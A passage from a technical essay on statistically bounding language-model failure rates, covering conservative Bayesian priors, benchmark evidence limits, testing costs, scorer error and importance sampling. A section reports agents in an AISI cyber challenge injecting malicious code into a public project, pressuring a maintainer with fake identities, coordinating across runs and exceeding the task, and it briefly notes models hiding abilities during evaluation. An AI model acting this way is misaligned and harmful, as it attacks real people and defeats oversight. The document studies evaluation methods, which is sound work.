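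Conservative Bayesian methods need only one or two statements that an assessor will vouch for. The analyst then uses the prior that fits those statements and gives the worst prediction. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed such a method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, after the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 10^-4 for the reactor's main protection software. Some seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of 10^-4, they could claim 10^-3 and treat it as certain.

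Bishop and colleagues investigated when this reasoning is justified. Let x be the assessor's doubt that the failure rate is at most y. The worst prior that fits this statement puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly y, and probability x on a system that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

(1 − x) · y + x = x + y − xy

To treat 10^-3 as a certain upper limit on the failure rate, an assessor would need to be 99.91% confident that the rate is below 10^-4. The doubt x usually matters far more than the claimed limit y. For example, someone who is 99% sure that a language model fails at most once in a billion demands still has to allow for a 1% chance that it fails on the next one.

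The bound falls quickly with testing, because a single success rules out a system that always fails. The worst prior then places the probability x on an intermediate failure rate, high enough to do harm but low enough that the system could plausibly have passed the test. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, the assessor is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005, and 50 clean demands reduce the bound from 0.0105 to 0.00057. If the assessor is 99% confident of a rate below one in a million, 1,000 clean demands reduce the bound from 1% to about 5 in a million.

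Testing cannot bring the bound on the failure probability below y, because the worst prior puts all of the assessor's favourable belief at exactly y. An assessor who wants a bound smaller than y has to justify a stronger prior belief. The worst prior also depends on which quantity is being bounded, so the chance of surviving a million demands needs its own calculation.

These bounds are useful only if the assessor has good grounds for the initial 99%. For a nuclear protection system, those grounds might include a simple design and extensive analysis of the code. A language model's developer has little comparable evidence of a failure rate below one in a million. If the confidence came from earlier tests, the developer can't count those tests again when updating.

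### When a program might never fail

An assessor can escape the limit y by giving some probability to perfection, which means a failure rate of exactly zero for the stated requirement. A system with any positive failure rate, however small, will almost certainly fail if it runs for long enough. Because a perfect system never fails, the probability of surviving any number of demands is at least the probability of perfection, as Bertolino and Strigini (1998) noted in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*. In one of their examples, a million cars make 3 billion trips in total. If the failure rate is 10^-9 per trip, the chance of no failures is only 5%. An assessor who is 90% sure that the software is perfect can put that chance at 90% or more.

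A clean test record is much stronger evidence if the program has some chance of being perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo worked out the worst case. If an assessor gives perfection a 50% chance and the program passes n demands, the next n demands have at least an 83% chance of being clean. If the assessor gives perfection a 90% chance, the figure is 97%. After a million clean demands, the next billion have at least a 50% chance of being clean with the 50% prior, compared with 0.1% for the uniform prior.

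These figures require no assumption about how often the program fails if it isn't perfect. Using a uniform prior for that case makes confidence in perfection grow too fast, because a few successes rule out most of the high failure rates. The prior looks pessimistic because its average failure rate is 50%, but Strigini and Povyakalo called this pessimism deceptive. With a 50% prior chance of perfection and 1,000 clean demands, the uniform prior gives the next 1,000 a 99.95% chance of being clean, while the worst case is still 83%.

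A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo considered this an advantage, since a failure in a supposedly faultless product should make people withdraw it and find the cause. An assessor who is 90% sure that a product is perfect still needs to test it, because if it is faulty, it might fail all the time. Bertolino and Strigini gave the example of the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system, which had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission but that one realistic test would have revealed.

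Bertolino and Strigini described two situations in which an assessor might reasonably be 90% sure that a program is perfect. In the first, the program is very simple, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and its developers have checked it thoroughly. In the second, the claim covers only one type of failure, which a formal proof excludes. Even then, the assessor would need to know how often similar programs or proofs had turned out to be faulty, and nobody was collecting those statistics. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, later proposed an experiment to test this kind of reasoning, which predicts failure-free operation from confidence that a program has no faults.

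### Why a language model can hardly earn this credit

A language model generates text by drawing one fragment, called a token, at each step. The formula that converts the model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, although computers round some extremely small ones to zero. If sampling excludes no tokens, any text up to the maximum length can therefore follow any prompt. If any of those texts would break the requirement, the failure rate can't be exactly zero.

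Operators often restrict sampling to the most probable tokens at each step, such as the top 40 or only the top one. All other tokens then have a probability of exactly zero, so a forbidden text may become impossible for a given prompt. Perfect reliability is no longer ruled out, but it requires every forbidden text to be impossible for every prompt that can occur in use. Restricting sampling can also make failures more frequent. If the most probable token has a 60% probability and leads to a wrong answer, always choosing it raises the prompt's elicitation probability to 100%.

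The mathematical difference between the two kinds of sampling matters less than it seems. Suppose a failure requires ten particular tokens in a row, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10^-60 per response, so it would never occur in any service. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) uses the term "quasi-perfection" for such cases, where the failure rate is too small to distinguish from zero in practice. One of its examples uses a threshold of 10^-7 per demand, which is far too high for a service with a billion requests a day.

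Neither kind of sampling provides evidence that the model is this reliable. A general-purpose model is very different from a simple threshold program, and it usually has no specification against which its behavior could be proved correct. Earlier models don't provide such evidence either, since users keep finding failures in them. An assessor should therefore assign almost no probability to the model perfectly meeting a broad requirement such as never helping with a crime.

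Narrow requirements are different. If a small program forces the output to be either "approve" or "refuse", the system might well never produce a malformed answer. But the assessor's confidence then rests on the program rather than the model, which may still approve the wrong payment.

### The evidential ceiling

Developers of language models often test safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring rule. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how far a clean benchmark result should change belief. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary and the consequences for test design as the paper's contribution.

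Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Either it produces harmful outputs at an elevated rate p, or it does so at an acceptable rate r·p, where r is usually one half. After n clean prompts, the likelihood ratio is

((1 − p) / (1 − r·p))^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on all 520 gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for a failure rate of 0.1% against one of 0.05%. An assessor who considered the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%.

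The evidential ceiling of a test is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. Kaur defines separate ceilings for evidence of safety and evidence of danger. For a benchmark, the strongest evidence of safety is a clean result on as many prompts as the budget allows. Summarising or relabelling the raw results afterwards can't raise the ceiling, but a more sensitive scorer can, because it counts more outputs as harmful and so raises the rates being compared.

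The paper's two theorems follow from the formula. Let N be the largest feasible number of independent trials, and let τ be the likelihood ratio that the assessor requires. The boundary is approximately

p = −ln(τ) / (N · (1 − r))

A feasible number of clean prompts can shift the odds as far as required if and only if the elevated rate is above the boundary. With N = 100,000 and r = τ = 1/2, the boundary is 1.4 × 10^-5. The table gives the number of clean prompts needed when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

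| Elevated rate | To halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur derives the required shift in belief from how bad each possible mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one needs the figures in the last column.

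The "impossibility" in the second theorem's name depends on N, the number of trials budgeted. Raising N from 100,000 to ten million would lower the boundary to 1.4 × 10^-7. Kaur acknowledges this by limiting the claim to budgets like today's.

The number of prompts needed also depends on r. Distinguishing a failure rate from one half as large takes about twice as many clean prompts as bounding it. Fewer than 5% of models with a 1% failure rate would pass 299 prompts without a failure, but it takes about 595 clean prompts to reduce the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate by a factor of 20. If the acceptable rate were 90% of the elevated one, the test would need ten times as many prompts as the bound. If the acceptable rate were far below the elevated one, the formula would reduce to the rule of three.

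The table also leaves out how often an acceptable model would produce a clean result. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 458 prompts in the first row only 10% of the time, and all 915 only 1% of the time. Both models would usually fail at least once, so the tester would have to compare the numbers of failures. Kaur writes that a laboratory using AdvBench on a category of harm with a 1% base rate may claim a tenfold shift towards safety. But a model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts only 0.5% of the time. The boundary determines which failure rates a clean result is evidence against, but it doesn't make a clean result likely.

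### A clean result compared with one failure

Kaur also compares a clean result with exactly one failure, measuring evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result gives 0.38 bits in favour of the lower rate, and one failure gives 0.63 bits in favour of the higher rate. If the lower rate is always half the higher, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%, which Kaur calls the crossing rate. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so it falls to about 7 in a million for 100,000 prompts.

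Kaur concludes that a clean result outweighs a single reproduced failure when the elevated rate is above the crossing rate. In the paper's example, the elevated rate is 1%, and a clean result carries 3.8 bits of evidence while one failure carries 2.8. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the tester should expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. Kaur points out that a single failure counts against the model only when the elevated rate is below twice the crossing rate, here about 0.27%. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the elevated rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

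A reproduced failure can also show whether the model is able to produce a certain harmful output at all. If the procedure wrongly reports such an output 1% of the time, one reproduced report multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by 100. A clean benchmark result hardly changes those odds, because a model that produces the output very rarely would probably pass too.

### How well a procedure separates safe from unsafe models

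The same formula works for attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's answers. Let q1 be the probability that a procedure gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and q0 the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. Each clean trial then provides

|log2((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))| bits

of evidence for safety. Kaur calls this the discrimination of the procedure. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one unsuccessful campaign provides 3.17 bits. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence at all. A high attack success rate, the share of attempts on which an attack works, is therefore not enough to make an unsuccessful attack informative.

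When an expert sends 100 prompts and chooses each one based on the previous answers, the whole campaign counts as one trial because the prompts are not independent. To get a second trial, someone has to start again with a different operator or random seed, without using anything learned in the first campaign.

This seems to be the most useful part of the paper, but the 90% and 10% figures are invented for illustration. To estimate q1, a laboratory needs a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed against them. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and hides its abilities, the estimate of q1 will be too high. Estimating q0 is even harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

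The comparison with 4,400 prompts also mixes resistance to attack with the failure rate in ordinary use. An unsuccessful campaign is evidence that skilled attackers can't easily break the model, but it doesn't show whether ordinary users will see a failure once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000. Kaur accepts that the boundary would move if someone found an adaptive method whose required effort grew more slowly than 1/p as failures became rarer, but the paper leaves open whether such a method exists.

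### Eight test suites

Kaur then applied the calculations to eight test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Only the number of items differs between the calculations, and the harm rates are assumptions. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model has a harm rate of 1% and another 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. None of the suites comes close:

| Suite | Items | Chance of detecting the difference |
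|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Ruling out a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 clean prompts, and seven of the eight suites are large enough. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995, more than any of the suites contains. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass AdvBench 59% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 10^-5 would take a suite about 140 times the size of the largest one.

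The suites don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A clean score on either would not put an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers, however many items the suite had. Kaur acknowledges these differences but defends comparing the suites, arguing that people cite all eight to support deployment.

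The calculations also assume that prompts are independent, but many benchmark prompts are variations on the same template. If each template has m variations and their results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ). With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent prompts.

In Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts drew a response that the scorer judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is what matters to users. Kaur looked at nine such documents from AI developers and found only one result with exact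 numbers of both harmful cases and trials. Kaur proposes that developers publish both numbers, along with the unit they counted and the correlation between related prompts.

Even a large benchmark with independent prompts would bound the failure rate only for prompts like its own. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a standard measure of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 against each other and 0.06 against the real requests. This difference is unsurprising because the benchmarks consist of harmful requests. Their prompts may still resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur had no data to check this. A clean result on these prompts gives no upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use without a further argument connecting the two distributions.

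## Random testing of language models and what it costs

In random testing, a tester runs the model on demands drawn from the operational profile and scores each result. By the rule of three, bounding the failure rate at p takes about 3/p tests without a failure. If each test costs c dollars,

cost = 3 · c / p

### The price of a test

Providers usually charge more for each token a model writes than for each token it reads. Suppose a large model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A 600-token prompt with a 300-token answer then costs about 1 cent.

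Agent tasks cost much more, because an agent typically rereads the whole history of the task at every call. For example, a task of 30 calls might start with 1,000 tokens of instructions and grow by 2,000 tokens per call, half of them written by the model. The model would read 900,000 tokens in total and write 30,000, for about $5. A task with twice as many calls would cost almost four times as much, unless the provider charges less for text it has already processed.

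Small models are far cheaper to test. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) puts the cost of 11,250 tests with short prompts at 95 cents, including an automatic scorer. That is less than a hundredth of a cent per test, or about 5 cents per million tokens, which is low even for a small model. The table uses this cost as a lower limit.

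| Kind of test | Price per test | Bound of 10^-3 (3,000 tests) | Bound of 10^-6 (3 million tests) | Bound of 10^-9 (3 billion tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, small model | $0.00008 | $0.25 | $250 | $250,000 |
| Short prompt, large model | $0.01 | $30 | $30,000 | $30 million |
| Long agent task | $5 | $15,000 | $15 million | $15 billion |

Any company that sells a language model can afford a $30,000 test. Only the largest developers could afford a $30 million test, and they would have to pay for it again each time they retrained the model. No developer would plausibly spend $15 billion on testing one version of an agent. With $1 million per version, a developer could bound the failure rate at 3 in 100 million for short prompts, but only at 1.5 in 100,000 for agent tasks.

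Published safety tests are much smaller than these prices would allow. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that commonly used sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some studies use as few as 40 of them. Testing 500 independent prompts would cost about $5 and, with no failures, would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. One reason the sets are small is that many studies run an attack on every prompt. In PAIR, the paper's example, one model rewrites a prompt until another produces a harmful answer. This can take 60 answers from each model, or about 60,000 written tokens in total, which at $25 per million costs $1.50 per prompt before any scoring.

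Scoring adds to the cost of every test. If a model of the same price reads 800 tokens and writes a 100-token verdict for each answer, a short test costs 1.7 cents instead of 1 cent. A person who needs one minute per answer would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, to score 3 million answers.

For short prompts, then, money stops being the main obstacle at a failure rate of around one in a million. From there on, a claim of reliability depends more on whether the scorer is accurate and the tests are independent.

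### When the scorer makes mistakes

Suppose a model fails once in a million answers, and its scorer catches every failure but also flags one good answer in 1,000. A million tests then produce about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, one true failure. More generally, if the scorer catches a share s of the failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good answers, the share of all answers it flags is

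s · p + f · (1 − p)

When p is far smaller than f, this is almost exactly f, so the raw count measures the scorer's error rate and contains almost no information about the model.

People can solve this by checking every flagged answer. At five minutes each and $50 an hour, checking the 3,000 false alarms from 3 million tests takes 250 hours and costs $12,500. Checking the 3 million false alarms from 3 billion tests takes 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, and costs $12.5 million. If each test costs 1 cent, checking the false alarms adds about 40% to the cost of testing, which is tolerable.

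Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't work nearly as well. Even if the tester knew f exactly, the number of false alarms in a million tests would typically vary by about 32 in either direction, so a count of 1,010 flagged answers could easily come from a model that never failed. A second automatic scorer could check the flagged answers more cheaply than people can, but it would also miss some true failures. If each scorer independently catches 90% of failures, the two in sequence catch 81%.

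Missed failures are harder to deal with, because nobody checks the answers that a scorer passes. If the scorer catches a share s of the failures, the bound on the failure rate after n tests rises from 3/n to 3/(s·n), so a scorer that catches half of them doubles the number of tests needed. For a bound of one in a million, that means 6 million tests for $60,000 instead of 3 million for $30,000.

The tester also has to measure s. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) shows how to do this for models that screen for attacks. The researchers take a set of examples that people have labelled as malicious, count how many the judge misses, and calculate an upper bound on its miss rate using the Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard method from 1934 that gives exact confidence limits for a proportion.

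Suppose a scorer misses 10 of 100 known failures. With 97.5% confidence, its miss rate is at most 17.6%, so s, the share of failures it catches, is at least 82.4%. If a perfect scorer found no failures in n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3.7/n at the same confidence level. Dividing by 0.824 to account for the imperfect scorer gives 4.5/n. This combined bound has at least 95% confidence, because the bounds on s and on the failure rate each have at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong. It is only about 50% higher than the 3/n bound that a perfect scorer would give at 95% confidence.

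This calculation assumes that the 100 known failures are a random sample of the failures that occur in use. If a model fails once in a million answers, collecting such a sample would take about 100 million tests and a more reliable scorer to find the failures. In practice, testers use failures they wrote or provoked themselves. A scorer may recognise these more easily than the rare failures that matter, and the formula can't correct for that.

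Testers also can't safely reuse an error rate measured on another model. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used automatic judges on about 5.3 million answers. The two judges' attack success rates differed by up to 25% for individual attacks and up to 24% for individual models, even though those four models were all derived from the same one. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers whenever a study introduces a new attack or defence. This would expose a badly broken scorer, but 100 checks without an error only show that the error rate is below about 3%. Showing that f is at most one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 good answers, all scored correctly.

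They also warn that false alarms accumulate when an attack gets many attempts. If a study counts an attack as successful when the judge flags any of 1,000 answers, and the judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, then 63% of attacks will appear to succeed against a model that gives only good answers.

### When the tests are not independent

A tester can easily run a million tests with only 1,000 different prompts. As explained earlier, if each prompt either always fails or never does, 1,000 clean runs of each support a bound of about 3 in 1,000 rather than 3 in a million. Most cases lie between these two figures. The earlier formula for prompts built from the same template also covers repeated runs. For k prompts with m runs each, it becomes

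effective number = k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same prompt. The table shows what this means for 1,000 prompts with 1,000 runs each.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of tests | Approximate bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 6 in a million |
| 0.01 | 91,000 | 33 in a million |
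| 0.1 | 9,900 | 300 in a million |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 in a million |

If a few prompts have an elicitation probability of q and all others never fail, the correlation ρ is about equal to q. With 1,000 runs per prompt, a tester would almost certainly notice any prompt that fails at least 1% of the time. A clean result therefore shows that at most about 3 in 1,000 prompts in the profile are of this kind. It doesn't show how often they would fail, because the tester has never seen one. Without other evidence about q, the tester has to assume the worst case, in which these prompts always fail.

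If prompts cost nothing, the best plan is to run each one only once. The bound is then 3 in a million whatever the correlation is. A company with a product in use can draw millions of different prompts from its records, but before launch someone has to write or generate them. If a new prompt costs $1, a run costs 1 cent and ρ is 0.1, the best number of runs per prompt is about 30. A budget of $1,300 then pays for 1,000 prompts with 30 runs each, which are equivalent to about 7,700 independent tests. If each prompt were run only once, the same budget would pay for fewer than 1,300 tests.

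Repeating a prompt is also a slow way to discover that a model can fail. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes attempts on many randomly chosen harmful requests from repeated attempts on one of them. It uses a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to describe how success rates vary between requests. Suppose the average success rate is 1% and the distribution's parameters are 0.1 and 9.9, so that most requests almost never succeed and a few succeed often. A hundred attempts then have a 63% chance of at least one success if each uses a different request, but only a 22% chance if they all use the same randomly chosen request, because that request is probably one that almost never succeeds.

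Running a single prompt many times bounds that prompt's elicitation probability. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft's Phi-4 model for the ingredients of an explosive and counted any answer that named one of three acids as harmful. They compared plain sampling with a direct search of the model's token probabilities, limiting each method to 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling produced no harmful answer, and its Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to about 26%, a width that corresponds to only about 12 answers. Using the search, they proved that the true probability was at least about 2 × 10^-14 with ordinary sampling. Plain sampling would need around 10^14 answers to produce a failure that rare.

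*BEAVER* (2025) separates the two sources of randomness. For each prompt, it calculates limits on the elicitation probability from the model's token probabilities, without sampling any answers. It then draws prompts at random from a stated distribution and applies the Clopper–Pearson formula to the number of risky ones. In a privacy test, a prompt counted as risky if the model had a more than 10% probability of revealing an email address from a leaked collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of prompts were risky for each of five models. Each prompt counts as one trial, so dependence between repeated answers does not affect the calculation.

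### Repeated sampling of a small set of prompts

Broadwater's method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST), takes its name from stress tests in electronics. The study tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. Standard benchmarks run each prompt once or a few times, so Broadwater ran each one three times to imitate this, and then up to 100 times.

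With three runs per prompt, two of the models looked almost equally safe. Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 runs per prompt, their failure rates were far apart, and the size of the difference depended on what counted as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
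| Harmful answers and unclear refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| All of these and incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times hides differences in reliability. But the number of runs can't explain the change in these scores, because three runs of the same prompts should give the same average failure rate as 100 runs, only with more noise. The benchmark gives full marks for a safe answer and half marks for an unclear refusal. Marked this way, the answers from the 100 runs give Gemma a score of 0.876 and GPT-OSS 0.924. Both are too far below the original scores for chance to be a likely explanation, so Broadwater probably judged answers differently in the two parts of the study.

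Additional runs help find prompts that fail occasionally. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance of passing three runs, but only a 37% chance of passing 100. Broadwater found that all four models had fewer prompts with no failures in the longer test, as one would expect even if their failure rates had stayed the same.

In the study, failure rates also varied with temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. As the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, the failure rate of GPT-OSS fell from about 8% to 3%. In a separate calibration test, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. Testing at zero makes results easier to reproduce, but it may overestimate or underestimate the failure rate of a product that runs at another temperature.

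APST would give only a weak bound on a model's failure rate even if the model passed every run. At temperature 0, each model produced 9,000 answers to 90 prompts. If the answers were independent, passing every run would put the failure rate below about 0.03%. If failures depended only on the prompt, the bound would be 3.3%, which is probably closer to the truth because repeated answers at temperature 0 should be very similar. Broadwater checked in a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), that the calibration test contained 100 separate samples for every prompt and temperature. This rules out accidental duplicates in the data but doesn't make the answers independent.

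Broadwater accepts that correlated answers would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. For the comparison of temperatures, the study therefore calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling the set of prompts, a sensible way to account for the correlation. The estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 runs per prompt, but they measured the failure rate only for those 90 prompts. Finding out how well that rate applies to other prompts would require testing new ones.

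### Conversations drawn from a defined distribution

Harm often emerges over several turns of a conversation, and small failure rates per answer add up over the turns, as they do over the tool calls in a task. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) derives a tighter guarantee for a whole conversation than multiplying the guarantees for single answers would give, by using regularities in how conversations develop.

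Testing whole conversations avoids the problem. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, begin with a set of queries and link those that are similar in meaning. They then define several random procedures for choosing a sequence of queries:

- One picks each query at random from the whole set.
- Another follows links between similar queries, and can be made to end on a harmful one.
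- An adaptive version reacts to the model. After an answer it tends to move closer to a harmful target, such as instructions for a bomb, and after a refusal it tends to step back.

For each procedure, the researchers draw conversations independently, have another model judge whether any answer is catastrophic, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval. The adaptive procedure also keeps the trials independent, because each whole conversation counts as one demand.

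The number of random tests needed to bound a failure rate does not depend on the number of possible conversations. Wang and colleagues note that 100 queries can form up to 10 billion sequences of five. If 299 randomly drawn conversations contain no catastrophic answer, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, whether there are a thousand possible sequences or 10 billion. Wang and colleagues also write that an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 means that at least 40% of the sequences can cause a catastrophic answer, but this is true only if all sequences are equally likely. Otherwise a few very common sequences could account for most of the 40%.

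Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier had the lowest risk among the models they tested, and Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest. A summary by members of the team, also called *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, reports a lower bound of more than 70% for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime. It attributes Nova Premier's low risk largely to built-in filters that often block unsafe content.

High lower bounds like these need very little testing. For example, 42 catastrophic conversations out of 50 would show that the rate is above 70%. A scorer that is wrong a few per cent of the time would hardly affect this conclusion. The same method could support an upper bound of one in a million, but it would take 3 million conversations, none of them catastrophic, and a far more accurate scorer. Either result would apply only to conversations generated by the chosen procedure, which real attackers don't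 have to follow.

### What test runs of recent agents measure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, with seven models taking part as agents. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

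Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 4.0% to 14.6%. The rates for individual models are less certain:

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The five other models averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that completes nine runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 28% (the 95% confidence bound), so the test provides very little evidence that any of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

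These intervals assume independent runs, but the runs AISI describes seem to have influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI counted 19 separate actions but traced most of them to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows.

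The conditions also differed from those of a public release. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The 8.2% rate applies to this mix of models, prompts and permissions, and can't be assumed to hold for ordinary customers.

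The evaluation was not designed to detect this kind of failure as it happened. AISI's security team noticed the behaviour when general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff then used automated tools and expert review to search the records of all the runs. Without that alert, an evaluation that recorded only whether each agent solved the challenge could have counted the affected runs as ordinary.

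Bounding the rate of such actions at one in a million would take 3 million runs without one, which would cost $15 million at $5 each. If the agents had live internet access, the harm would be a bigger problem than the expense, because an agent that misbehaved once in 10,000 runs would target real people or organisations in about 300 of the 3 million runs. AISI now plans to restrict internet access during these tests and to monitor the agents. Testers who need millions of runs will have to use simulated targets, and an agent may behave differently if it can tell that they are simulated.

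## Sampling more often where failures occur

If a tester picks inputs at random, a reliable model will handle almost all of them correctly. A tester who knows where the model tends to fail can instead use importance sampling, which means testing those inputs more often than they occur in use, then reweighting the results to estimate the true failure rate.

### Reweighting the results

As before, P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and q(x) is its elicitation probability. Suppose the tester draws inputs from a different distribution, S(x). Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure rate by S(x) gives

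failure rate = sum of P(x) · q(x) = sum of S(x) · [P(x) / S(x)] · q(x)

The tester can therefore draw n inputs from S, run the model once on each, and count each failure as P(x)/S(x) instead of 1:

estimate = (1/n) · sum of P(x)/S(x) over all failed tests

On average this equals the true failure rate, as long as S gives some probability to every input that can both occur and fail.

The shop's model overpays on 1 in 1,000 partial refunds in a foreign currency, and these refunds make up 1% of requests. If we assume for now that the model never overpays on anything else, its overall failure rate is 10^-5. The number of failures in a test typically varies by about its square root, so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. Random testing needs 10 million requests to produce that many, but a tester who draws only foreign-currency partial refunds needs 100,000. These refunds are 100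 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure counts as 1/100 of a failure. The estimated overall failure rate is therefore (100 × 1/100) / 100,000, or 10^-5. At 1 cent per test, the cost falls from $100,000 to $1,000.

The 10% here is a typical error. Getting within 10% with 95% confidence takes 3.8 times as many tests under either plan, hence the earlier figure of 38 million.

The saving could be even larger. If S contained only inputs that always fail, in proportion to how often they occur, every test would fail and have a weight equal to the failure rate, so one test would give the right answer. But the tester would already need to know the failure rate to calculate that weight.

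### How Kim and colleagues find the failing inputs

Kim and colleagues, who considered random testing infeasible for highly reliable models, let a program learn S from the failures it finds. Their method has five steps:

1. They turn nine school arithmetic problems into templates with blanks. In one template, someone juggles a number of balls, a certain fraction of them are golf balls, and a certain fraction of those are blue. Filling the blanks with different names, places and numbers gives roughly 100,000 versions of each template. All versions are equally likely, so P is known exactly, and a formula supplies the correct answer.
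2. The model answers each version several times, between 4 and 24 depending on the experiment. The test counts as a failure if the majority answer is wrong or there is a tie.
3. A procedure called the cross-entropy method learns where failures occur. It runs for ten rounds, each with between 500 and 100,000 problems, starting from the original distribution. After each round it keeps only the failures, weights them by P/S, and calculates how often each value of each blank appears among them. The next distribution is a mixture of 10% of these shares and 90% of the current distribution, so one unusual round can't change it much.
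4. The final distribution draws 10%, 30% or 50% of its problems from the original distribution. This is called defensive mixing. If the share is λ, no failure can count as more than 1/λ, so a failure in an unexpected place can't have an unlimited effect on the estimate.
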